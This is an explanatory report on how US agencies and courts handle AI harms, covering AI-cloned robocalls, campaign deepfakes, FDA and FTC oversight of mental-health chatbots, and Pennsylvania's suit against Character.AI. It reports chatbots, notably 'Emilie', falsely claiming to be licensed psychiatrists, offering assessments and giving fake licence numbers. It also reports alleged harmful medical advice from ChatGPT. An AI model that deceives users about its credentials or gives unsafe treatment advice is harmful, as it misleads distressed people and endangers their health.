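The delay depends more on how officials classify a product than on how long they take to classify it. If they conclude that an existing law covers the product, they can begin at once, but if they conclude that none does, they have to wait for a legislature to act. This happened with some chatbots that Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover when Parliament passed it in 2023.

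Factual uncertainty about whether an AI was involved mostly slows noticing and investigating the harm, while legal uncertainty slows classifying it and all the steps that depend on the classification. An agency whose rule applies whether or not anyone used AI (a technology-neutral rule) can often skip the classification and go straight to finding out who did what.

### Eighteen days for a cloned voice

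On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls in a clone of President Biden's voice. The voice urged them to save their vote for November, and the caller ID showed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic party.

The state attorney general's office announced an investigation the day after the calls, and on 6 February it named two Texas companies it had linked to them. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC issued a unanimous declaratory ruling, an agency's formal statement of what existing law means.

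The law was the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. The FCC ruled that a voice generated by AI is "artificial". Congress was not thinking of voice cloning in 1991, but "artificial" was broad enough to cover it, so the FCC needed no new statute.

The FCC was a little slower than the 18 days suggest. It had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023, and classification took about 12 weeks from then. By the time the fake Biden call made the question urgent, 26 state attorneys general had urged the FCC to treat AI voices as artificial, and its staff had the public's comments and knew the arguments.

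The penalties did not depend on the classification. The FCC traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and in September 2024 fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act. That law forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, and it would also have applied if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million for breaking rules on verifying callers' numbers, which also apply whether or not a call uses AI.

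The FCC fined Kramer about eight months after the calls. The investigation and the agency's ordinary penalty procedure took up nearly all of that time. The unclear category probably added no delay, because the classification took place during the investigation and the lawyers had another law to use.

Settling the category quickly did not guarantee a conviction or payment of the fine. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic party had refused to recognise it. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. Kramer also told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

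### Sixteen months for a petition

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance laws, took much longer on a related question. In May 2023, the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned it to clarify that an existing ban on fraud covers deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) in campaign advertising.

The ban forbids a candidate to pose as speaking or acting for another candidate on a matter that damages that other candidate. It plainly covers a forged letter on a rival's notepaper, but it is less clear whether it covers a fake video of the rival confessing to a crime. One could argue that the video's maker is speaking as the rival by inventing the rival's words, or that the video is simply a lie about the rival, which the ban was never meant to reach. This legal question is harder than the one the FCC had to settle about the word "artificial".

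The FEC's structure also slowed its response. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most major decisions need four votes. In June 2023 the commissioners split three to three on whether to ask for public comments. Public Citizen filed a revised petition in July, the commissioners agreed in August to seek comments, and the comment period closed in October. In September 2024, eleven months later, the FEC declined to write a new rule.

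The FEC issued an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology a candidate uses. Both agencies eventually decided that an old law could cover AI, the FCC in 12 weeks on the longer count and the FEC in 16 months.

Factors other than the unclear category also contributed to the difference. The FEC had a harder text to interpret, its members were evenly split between the parties, and it was dealing with campaign speech, where a mistake could look like interference in an election. Its chairman, the Republican Sean Cooksey, also thought it should wait for Congress and study how campaigns were actually using AI. Sixteen months is therefore an upper limit on the delay caused by the unclear category in this case, and the true figure could be far smaller. The outcome was also weaker, because the FEC's interpretation left open exactly which deepfakes count as posing as a rival, which was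 the hard part of the question.

### Two agencies and the same advertisement

In May 2024, while the FEC was still considering the petition, FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel proposed requiring broadcasters, cable companies and satellite companies to tell audiences when a political advertisement contained AI-generated material. The proposal would not have banned such material.

Cooksey objected in a letter the following month. He argued that Congress had given the FEC exclusive power over civil enforcement of federal campaign laws, including the disclaimers that advertisements must carry. He said an FCC rule would intrude on that power, might contradict the FEC's decisions, and would confuse campaigns if introduced shortly before an election.

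The FCC based its case on the Communications Act, which gives it authority over broadcasters regardless of what they transmit. Stations already had to identify the sponsors of advertisements and keep public files on political ones, so a notice about AI would be a similar duty. On this view, the FCC would regulate stations while the FEC continued to regulate candidates. The FEC's Democratic vice-chair, Ellen Weintraub, agreed that the two agencies' powers could complement each other.

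The FCC's argument seems stronger on the narrow question of whether it can require anything of a broadcaster. Cooksey had the better argument on the risk of conflict, since a campaign could have faced two federal definitions of the same thing. A judge inclined to look for a single agency in charge, as in the offshore-rig case, might have preferred the FEC.

No court had to decide the dispute because the FCC never adopted a final rule under Rosenworcel. It voted three to two in July 2024 to seek comments on the proposal, but she left in January 2025 and Brendan Carr, who had voted against it, became chairman. One of his objections was that the rule would cover a television advertisement but not the same advertisement online, where the FCC lacked the power to impose it. Both the FCC and the FEC claimed authority over the television version, but the FEC was the only agency that might have regulated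 the online one, and it had just declined to write a rule.

The FEC lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, when departures left it with fewer than four commissioners. Without a quorum, it can't issue rules or penalties. Its interpretation of the fraud ban remains the federal position unless a later commission or Congress changes it. The FCC's ruling on cloned voices is now easier to challenge in court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial judges hearing lawsuits under the 1991 telephone law don't have to follow the FCC's reading of it. A company sued over AI-voiced calls can now ask the judge to decide independently whether a cloned voice is "artificial".

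## Is a chatbot used for emotional support a medical device or a consumer product?

US federal law can treat such a chatbot as either, depending mostly on what its maker says it is for. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, while the same software sold as a way to relax usually isn't. The FDA does not currently regulate general assistants such as ChatGPT as devices, although many people use them as therapists. The FTC can act against the maker of any of these products, but must show that the maker deceived customers or harmed them unfairly.

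### What makes software a device

The legal definition of a device depends on intended use, so a program that only displays text on a phone can be a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress narrowed the definition to exclude software that its maker intends for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease.

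Officials can infer a maker's intent from its claims, the product's design and the circumstances in which it distributes the product, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). If the company behind the widow's counsellor wrote "not a medical device" in its terms of service but ran advertisements promising an end to panic attacks, the FDA could rely on the advertisements.

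Some products meet the definition of a medical device, but the FDA uses "enforcement discretion" and chooses not to apply its rules to them because it thinks the risk is low. One example is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when they feel more anxious. Another sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction.

A user can't tell an app that isn't a medical device from a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, because the FDA reviews neither. The difference matters when something goes wrong. If Congress excluded the product, the FDA has no power over it as a device. If the FDA is only exercising discretion, it has jurisdiction and could start enforcing the rules after a scandal, but until then it doesn't take responsibility for the product.

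The FDA sorts the devices it regulates into three classes by risk. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can usually get clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category. High-risk devices need full approval based on their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

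By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI. Most require a prescription, and each is for a specific condition, such as insomnia. Chatbots are hard to fit into this system because a user may talk to the same one about insomnia, a divorce and everyday problems.

### The wellness policy of January 2026

Makers of companion apps mostly rely on the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding policy reissued on 6 January. It covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. The FDA does not intend to examine such products to decide whether they are devices, so for many of them that legal question may never be answered.

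The policy's first test is whether the maker's claims concern only general health, such as stress management, relaxation, self-esteem or sleep, without mentioning any disease. If the maker mentions a disease, it can claim only that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" it, and the connection must be medically accepted.

The wording of a claim can change a product's legal position. The FDA accepts a claim that software tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help the user live well with anxiety, but not a claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder".

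A product with an acceptable claim must also be low risk. It is not low risk if it is invasive, implanted, or uses a technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA's examples of products that are not low risk are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers, implants and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity. The policy gives no example of a product that is dangerous because of what it tells people, which is the main danger of a chatbot.

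The FDA also advises makers to check whether it actively regulates products of the same type. This could matter for chatbots because the agency already regulates computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. A companion app that takes users through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy looks a good deal like one of those devices, unlike an app that asks users about their day.

The 2026 revision did little to settle any of this. Its main addition concerns wearable sensors, such as watches that estimate blood pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the revision does not specifically address AI products and that questions remain about generative AI.

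The FDA's policy might still exclude some chatbots, because it doesn't cover products whose "functionality" includes treatment guidance intended to inform or direct medical management. "Stop taking your tablets" sounds like treatment guidance. But the exclusion appears in the middle of the discussion of sensors, and a maker could argue that it never intended its chatbot to produce that sentence.

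"Consumer product" also has a technical meaning in US law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees the safety of consumer products, but its authority generally excludes medical devices. The FDA notes that it may consult the commission about which of them has jurisdiction over a wellness product. The commission doesn't automatically have jurisdiction over every chatbot the FDA declines to regulate. Its law was written for articles such as toys and heaters, and it is doubtful that a chatbot with no physical part counts as an article.

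### Three chatbots

The table applies these rules to an app that claims to treat depression, a wellness companion with three possible advertisements, and a general assistant.

| Chatbot | What the maker says | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment app | "Treats depression" | A device that needs FDA authorisation |
| Wellness companion | "Helps you relax and feel good about yourself" | Not a device, if it is low risk |
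| Wellness companion | "Encourages good sleep, which may help you live well with anxiety" | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules |
| Wellness companion | "Helps treat your anxiety disorder" | A device that needs FDA authorisation |
| General assistant | Nothing about health | The FDA has not treated it as a device |

A treatment app is easy to classify as a medical device, but its maker would still have trouble finding a similar product to compare it with, because the existing rules cover programs without AI that patients use alongside their usual care. A chatbot that provides therapy by itself would probably need a De Novo request and a clinical trial.

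The wellness companion is harder to classify because its software could be identical in all three rows. A real example is Ash, an app from Slingshot AI. Thomas Hull, a psychologist who spoke for the company at an FDA meeting in November 2025, described Ash as support for stress and relationship problems, built on an AI model specialised in psychology. Asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medicine, Hull said that the app repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care. These notices help show what the company intends, but they do much less to control what a distressed person uses the app for.

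For a general assistant, the evidence of intent is mixed. Its maker may say nothing about treating illness, or may deny that the product does so. The design is usually general, but one of the press articles the FDA cites is a PC Mag test of the "therapist persona" of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A company that builds such a persona is less able to claim that it has no therapeutic purpose. The circumstances of distribution are the evidence most open to dispute, because the large AI companies know that some customers use their products for therapy.

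Under the FDA's regulation on intended use, a company's knowledge that doctors are using an authorised device in a new way does not by itself show that the company intends that use. The rule doesn't directly cover a consumer chatbot that the FDA has never authorised, but it suggests that the agency would want more than usage statistics as evidence of intent.

This is why the FDA would have little basis to act if the widow's adviser had been a free general assistant, even though the assistant could give the same advice that a regulated therapy app would have to prove it never gives.

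### How far use departs from the claims

Several kinds of evidence suggest that many people use general chatbots for mental health. In a *JMIR Mental Health* study cited by the trade news site MedTech Dive, nearly a quarter of people who used large language models (the AI models behind most chatbots) reported using one for mental health. The figure in the Pew survey was lower, at one in ten American adults, as expected, since Pew also counted adults who don't use these models.

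Steptoe, a law firm, notes that "therapy/companionship" came first in Harvard Business Review's 2025 ranking of uses of generative AI. The ranking doesn't measure how many people rely on chatbots for therapy, so it is weaker evidence than a survey. Steptoe also cites OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. They were only about 0.15% of its users, but few mental-health services reach that many people in a week.

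A chatbot's answers can also go beyond the uses its maker claims for it. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 on medical scenarios, with instructions to stay within the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device. Both models did so on preventive care questions. In emergency scenarios, all of GPT-4's answers and about half of Llama-3's were device-like, for example because they recommended a specific diagnosis or treatment.

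The experiment shows that telling a model to avoid device-like output may not prevent it. It doesn't establish that GPT-4 was legally a device, since that depends on the maker's intention and the researchers measured output. The scenarios also involved physical medicine, so the rates are weak evidence about conversations on grief or loneliness, and both models are now old.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that AI models include medical disclaimers in their answers less often than they used to. The study tested models with questions that patients might search for online and with medical images such as mammograms. A disclaimer is one of the few ways a user can learn what a product is not for. Without it, the maker's stated purpose may appear only in the terms of service.

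### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices held 1,614 authorisations on 29 September, none of them for a generative-AI mental-health product, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026). Moen writes for an app company, and the page omits a discussion paper that the FDA published in August, but the finding agrees with other evidence. The FDA stated in November 2025 that none of its more than 1,200 authorised AI devices was for mental health, and Steptoe reported the same in July 2026.

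Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised generative AI for any purpose. A spokeswoman for its parent department told MedTech Dive that it had not. But according to Steptoe, the FDA cleared UpDoc's diabetes app in December 2025. UpDoc calls the app the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The two accounts may differ in what they count as authorising generative AI. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug-dose calculators.

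An insulin app can keep the conversation separate from the medical decision. That design would be hard to copy for talking therapy because the conversation is the treatment.

In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting the authorisation it usually requires. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The pilot may produce useful evidence, but a patient could receive AI therapy under an FDA programme before the agency has judged whether it works.

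The maker of Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that relied mostly on scripted replies, took the medical route by seeking FDA authorisation for a version of the product, but closed the app on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, told the health-news outlet STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that the FDA had not worked out how to regulate the newer language models, which the company wanted to use.

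This is one founder's explanation, and a company with a scripted chatbot also had to compete with free assistants that could talk about anything. Still, the incentive Darcy described is real. A company that says its chatbot treats depression has to pay for trials and wait for a decision, while a rival that doesn't mention depression can offer a similar conversation right away. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, said that most generative-AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

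### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI in mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The panel was asked to discuss products that were clearly devices, so the meeting could not settle the regulatory status of the general assistants many people already use.

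The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes an imaginary product that the agency presented to the committee. An adult diagnosed with major depression is tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

The panel thought the chatbot could reach rural patients, help people who were waiting for an appointment and detect when someone was getting worse. But it might invent facts, miss signs that a therapist would catch or give unsafe advice. Members wanted a doctor to examine the patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsened. They also wanted a button in the app to reach human help.

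The FDA then asked the panel about increasingly risky uses of the chatbot, first selling it without a prescription to people with a diagnosis, then letting it diagnose depression by itself, and finally letting it diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The panel grew more worried at each stage. Members thought current systems could not reliably detect suicidal thinking or rule out a physical illness that causes similar symptoms.

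The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman, a committee member, said the proposal for sales without a prescription "would make me very nervous" (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). He would consider such sales only for mild depression. When the FDA asked about patients aged 21 and under, Bhatt said the committee was "so concerned that we don't know what to say".

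Jessica Jackson of the charity Mental Health America said the non-prescription version sounded more like a wellness app than a therapy device, and that the FDA would have to define what it considers therapy. The FDA's wellness policy sorts products by their claims and physical risks, and does not define therapy.

The panel also asked for better trials. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College presented Therabot, a chatbot trained on conversations written by experts, which had improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental-health treatment. They disagreed partly about what counts as high quality. The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, and the panel wanted tougher comparisons, since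 people may improve simply because they are finally getting some kind of help.

### A paper that starts after the difficult question

The FDA took its next public step nine months later, on 18 August 2026, when it published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It asked for comments by 19 October.

The paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how bad the consequences would be if it were wrong. A program that explains what depression is would rank low on the first measure, while one that changes a patient's treatment on its own would rank high on both. The FDA also suggests testing AI somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with benchmark exams followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to its press release. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product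 goes on sale if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards.

All of this applies only if a product is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies a gap in the FDA's paper. The FDA acknowledges that people use generative AI for many health care purposes, "some or all of which" may fall outside its oversight, but it does not say which. The maker of a companion app may therefore be unable to tell from the FDA's paper whether any of it applies to the app.

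According to the FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It also doesn't address whether the FDA could take the approaches it describes under its existing powers or would need new ones from Congress.

Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. When the FDA first considered AI devices in general, it published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. This time it received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA also plans to issue guidance this fiscal year on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices. That would help the maker of a depression app design a trial, but it might not help someone harmed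 by a general assistant.

The FDA has some good reasons for going slowly, since a badly drawn definition of therapy could include meditation apps or leave out a chatbot that avoids a few medical words. But the paper postpones the question that determines who is responsible, and a more detailed system for assessing devices doesn't reduce the number of products that fall outside it.

### What the FTC can do without classifying anything

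The FTC can call a company's claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC could bring a deception case against a company that claims without good evidence that its app treats depression. It would have a harder case against a wellness companion that promises only to help people relax, since many users probably do relax. The case would be stronger if the company had also falsely promised that the app was safe for teenagers or kept conversations private.

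For a general assistant with no health claims, the FTC would probably have to argue unfairness. The widow's injury was clearly substantial. The company would reply that she could have asked her doctor before stopping the tablets and that millions of people benefit from the product. The FTC might answer that a grieving person who has confided in a chatbot for weeks is not well placed to doubt it. That argument seems reasonable, but the FTC would be far less certain to win with it than in a case about a false advertisement.

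Avoiding medical claims therefore weakens both the FDA's case that the chatbot is a device and the FTC's case that the company deceived anyone, though the chatbot may be no safer.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they deal with the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies had to respond, but the FTC issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In July 2026 the law firm Steptoe described the orders as still outstanding.

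The FTC opened an enforcement investigation in summer 2026 and in October subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC declined to say more, so it is unclear whether the inquiry covers emotional support. The "safety incidents" could just as well be the break-ins by AI agents earlier in the year.

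The FTC could therefore start sooner than the FDA, but it has not yet brought a known case or reached a known settlement over a chatbot's emotional support. It also acts mostly after the fact. It can punish a false claim that an app is safe, but it has no system for testing the app before a depressed person downloads it. Some states have gone further by using their professional licensing laws.

### Are these chatbots already devices?

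Some patient advocates want the FDA to use its existing power to regulate AI companions as medical devices. At the November meeting, Sneha Dave, who runs Generation Patient, urged it to do so because young people with chronic illnesses already use them for mental-health support. The legal argument for this is stronger than it may look, because a product's design and distribution can show its intended use, as can its advertising. If a company gives a chatbot a therapist's manner, knows that distressed people rely on it and trains it to respond to them, the absence of treatment claims should not alone decide whether it is a medical device.

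The main objection to this argument is that it would turn almost anything into a medical device. People also use diaries and search engines for emotional support, and diary makers know this. Treating safety training as evidence of medical intent could also backfire, because a company that trained its chatbot to recognise suicidal users and send them to a crisis line would look more like a device maker than one that did nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger for a chatbot with a therapist persona than for a general-purpose assistant, and usage figures alone probably wouldn't be enough to show that either is a medical device.

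Hull made the opposite case on behalf of Slingshot AI. He argued that people turn to generative AI because they can't get other help, that a well-designed wellness product is low risk, and that the FDA's existing framework deals with the main dangers. On this view, new controls would mostly remove the more careful products. Woebot's closure gives the argument some weight, since people who lost the app may have moved to an assistant with no clinical design rather than to a therapist.

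Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, disputed that wellness and mental illness are separate markets. She argued that a user may begin with a mild problem and quickly reach a crisis while using the same app. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for a policy that classifies a product once, based on what its maker says at the start. It suggests that "low risk" should depend partly on how an app behaves when a conversation turns serious, which the FDA could test. It doesn't imply that every companion app needs a clinical trial.

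The fear that the FDA would have to license all of ChatGPT also seems exaggerated. The agency regulates software by function, so it could in principle treat a therapist mode as a device and not regulate the chatbot's use for recipes or computer code. This would be harder if the therapy happened in the ordinary chat window, as it did for the widow.

More FDA control could also make it harder for injured users to seek compensation. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the committee that companies might use an FDA authorisation as a defence against such claims. A dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harms are now before a single court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has no FDA authorisation to cite in its defence.

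## Can a chatbot be treated as an unlicensed therapist?

A chatbot might be treated as an unlicensed therapist if it claims to be a therapist. Pennsylvania has asked a court to find that a company is practising medicine without a licence because one of its chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Licensing law governs the conduct of a profession, so a licensing board can act without first deciding whether the chatbot is a medical device or what its maker intended it for. But legislators wrote most of these laws with human impostors in mind, and the laws may not cover a program that gives medical advice without claiming any qualification.

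### A psychiatrist called Emilie

The Pennsylvania Department of State licenses professionals in the state. After Governor Josh Shapiro's budget address in February 2026, it set up a 12-member AI task force and a form, a hotline and an email address for reporting bots that may be practising a profession without a licence, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. If the widow lived in Pennsylvania, she could report her counsellor there without knowing whether it was a person or a chatbot, because the department would have a reason to look into an unlicensed therapist in either case.

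According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), one of the department's investigators opened a free account on Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters, often written by other users. The investigator searched for "psychiatry", found a large number of characters and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April, Emilie had had about 45,500 interactions with users.

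The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." Emilie also claimed to have gone to medical school at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be on the British medical register. When he asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a licence number that was not valid for practising medicine in the state.

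On 1 May 2026, about three months after the task force began work, the department and its State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind the site, in Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court. They could move this quickly partly because they didn't need a new law.

### What the state has to prove

Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, only a medical doctor may practise medicine or purport to practise it. No one else may "hold forth" as authorised to practise, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in any other way. The state argues that using the title of psychiatrist and giving a false licence number both break the Act. Cooley (2026), a law firm, thinks that each of Emilie's claims could serve as evidence, alone or in combination.

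The holding-forth rule lets the state avoid the hardest question in the case, which is whether an AI can practise medicine at all or only repeats material from the internet. Press coverage such as the Lewistown Sentinel's *Pa. sues AI company over medical chatbots* (2026) raised this question. Someone who hangs a fake diploma on the wall breaks the Act before treating anybody. The court could likewise rule against the company without deciding whether a chat about tiredness was medicine.

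The board also doesn't have to show that Emilie hurt anyone. This suits an agency that tests products for risks itself, because it can act before a patient ends up in hospital. If the court finds unlawful practice, the Act requires it to order the company to stop. The state seeks only that order in its petition, though it is also seeking a preliminary injunction to apply while the case continues. Even if the state won completely, someone like the widow would receive no money.

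The theory is much weaker against an adviser that claims no credentials. If a general assistant told the widow to stop her tablets but never pretended to be a doctor, the board would have to argue that the advice was itself the practice of medicine. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit that comes close to testing this, because it alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

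In December 2025, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C., took a broader position, writing to 13 AI and technology companies that "it is illegal to provide mental health advice without a license". Read literally, this would make it illegal for priests, advice columnists and relatives to give such advice. Any workable rule has to separate therapy from ordinary comfort. That is easier with a human therapist, who usually advertises, charges and keeps appointments, than with a chatbot that can move from one to the other within a single conversation.

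### Who is the practitioner?

The state says Character Technologies is responsible because it allowed Emilie, a chatbot character, to pose as a doctor while talking to the public. But a user created Emilie, according to the law firm Dechert, and users have made more than 18 million characters on the site. The company might argue that it is no more responsible for Emilie than a web forum is for a fake doctor who posts there. A federal law generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, and the Sentinel reported that the case could help push courts to decide whether that protection covers chatbots.

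The argument is stronger for Emilie's title than for the licence number, because a user presumably chose the description "Doctor of psychiatry". But the company's AI model wrote the replies, and it seems unlikely that whoever created Emilie supplied a Pennsylvania licence number in advance.

The journalist White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that characters on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked. White used some existing characters and created others by typing in a description that would produce a doctor. Since the false numbers came from unrelated characters on several companies' sites, the most likely cause is how AI models play roles, rather than mischief by particular users. Because White prompted the characters for their numbers, the test doesn't show how often chatbots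 mislead people who aren't testing them.

There are also practical reasons to hold the company responsible. Emilie's author may be anonymous, may live abroad and may never have expected anyone to take the character seriously. Suing that person would remove one character, while the company could stop all its characters from claiming licences. A court can't hold the company liable just because that would be convenient, but these reasons may well affect how a judge reads a statute meant to protect patients.

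### Does it help to call it fiction?

Character Technologies declined to discuss the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* reported that a company spokesperson said user-created characters "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying", and that every chat has a prominent disclaimer. The disclaimers warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to Dechert, the company also argues that a person who has been told a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

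Reliance matters less here than when a customer sues a company for misleading him, because the Medical Practice Act doesn't require the board to find a victim. The disclaimers help the company mainly if they mean that Emilie was playing a role rather than holding itself out as a doctor. An actor who plays a surgeon on television is not holding himself out as one. Derek Leben, who teaches AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that Character.AI differs from ChatGPT and Claude because it openly markets itself as a fictional role-playing site.

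The comparison with an actor works for most of what happens on the site, but less well for Emilie, because a television surgeon doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms or offer to assess them. When a user describes what sounds like depression and asks whether the doctor has a licence in his state, he may be playing along, or he may sincerely want to know. He can't tell from a notice on the page whether the answer is part of the role-play or meant as fact. However, the investigator knew he was talking to a chatbot, so his conversation is poor evidence that real users believe these characters.

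New York legislators have tried to settle the point by statute. The state senate passed S7263A on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. Chatbot operators could not avoid liability under the bill by telling users they are talking to a chatbot, and the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. The bill would not affect the Pennsylvania case.

The company could also invoke the constitutional right to free speech as a defence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered that defence in a mother's suit blaming Character.AI for her son's suicide. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). The parties settled, and the mother dropped the case in October 2026, so no court answered the question on full evidence.

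A case about human doctors gives Pennsylvania some support. A federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state physicians need a New Jersey licence before they consult patients there by video or phone. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, the court found that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and does not trigger the strictest free-speech test. But a Pennsylvania state court doesn't have to follow that decision, and the doctors in that case were actually practising medicine.

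### The company goes bankrupt

The Pennsylvania case seemed unresolved more than five months after it began. A coalition of attorneys general described only the medical board's allegations when it told a bankruptcy court about the case on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy two days earlier, which its chief executive blamed on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

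Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but not those brought by governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania can probably continue its case. The greater difficulty is that Emilie may soon have a new owner. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the site, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

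Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). An order for the old company to stop practising medicine could therefore have little effect once a new one runs the site. Pennsylvania could sue the new owner if the site's chatbots still posed as doctors, but it might have to start the case over.

The attorneys general tried to deal with this through the bankruptcy court. They wanted the sale to carry nine conditions. One would require any buyer to remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and the other eight covered matters such as age checks and chat data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract the company filed on 5 November included none of the nine. The judge could still write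 some of them into the order approving the sale. The company says the winning bidder will maintain its safety standards.

Several of these states had been investigating Character.AI since the 2024 suicide lawsuit. They found possible violations, including chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and negotiated with the company, but it went bankrupt before they reached an agreement. By mid-October only Kentucky's attorney general had sued it, in January. Dozens of officials had jurisdiction over the company, but the only action aimed specifically at its chatbots posing as doctors came from a medical board.

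### Laws written for therapy chatbots

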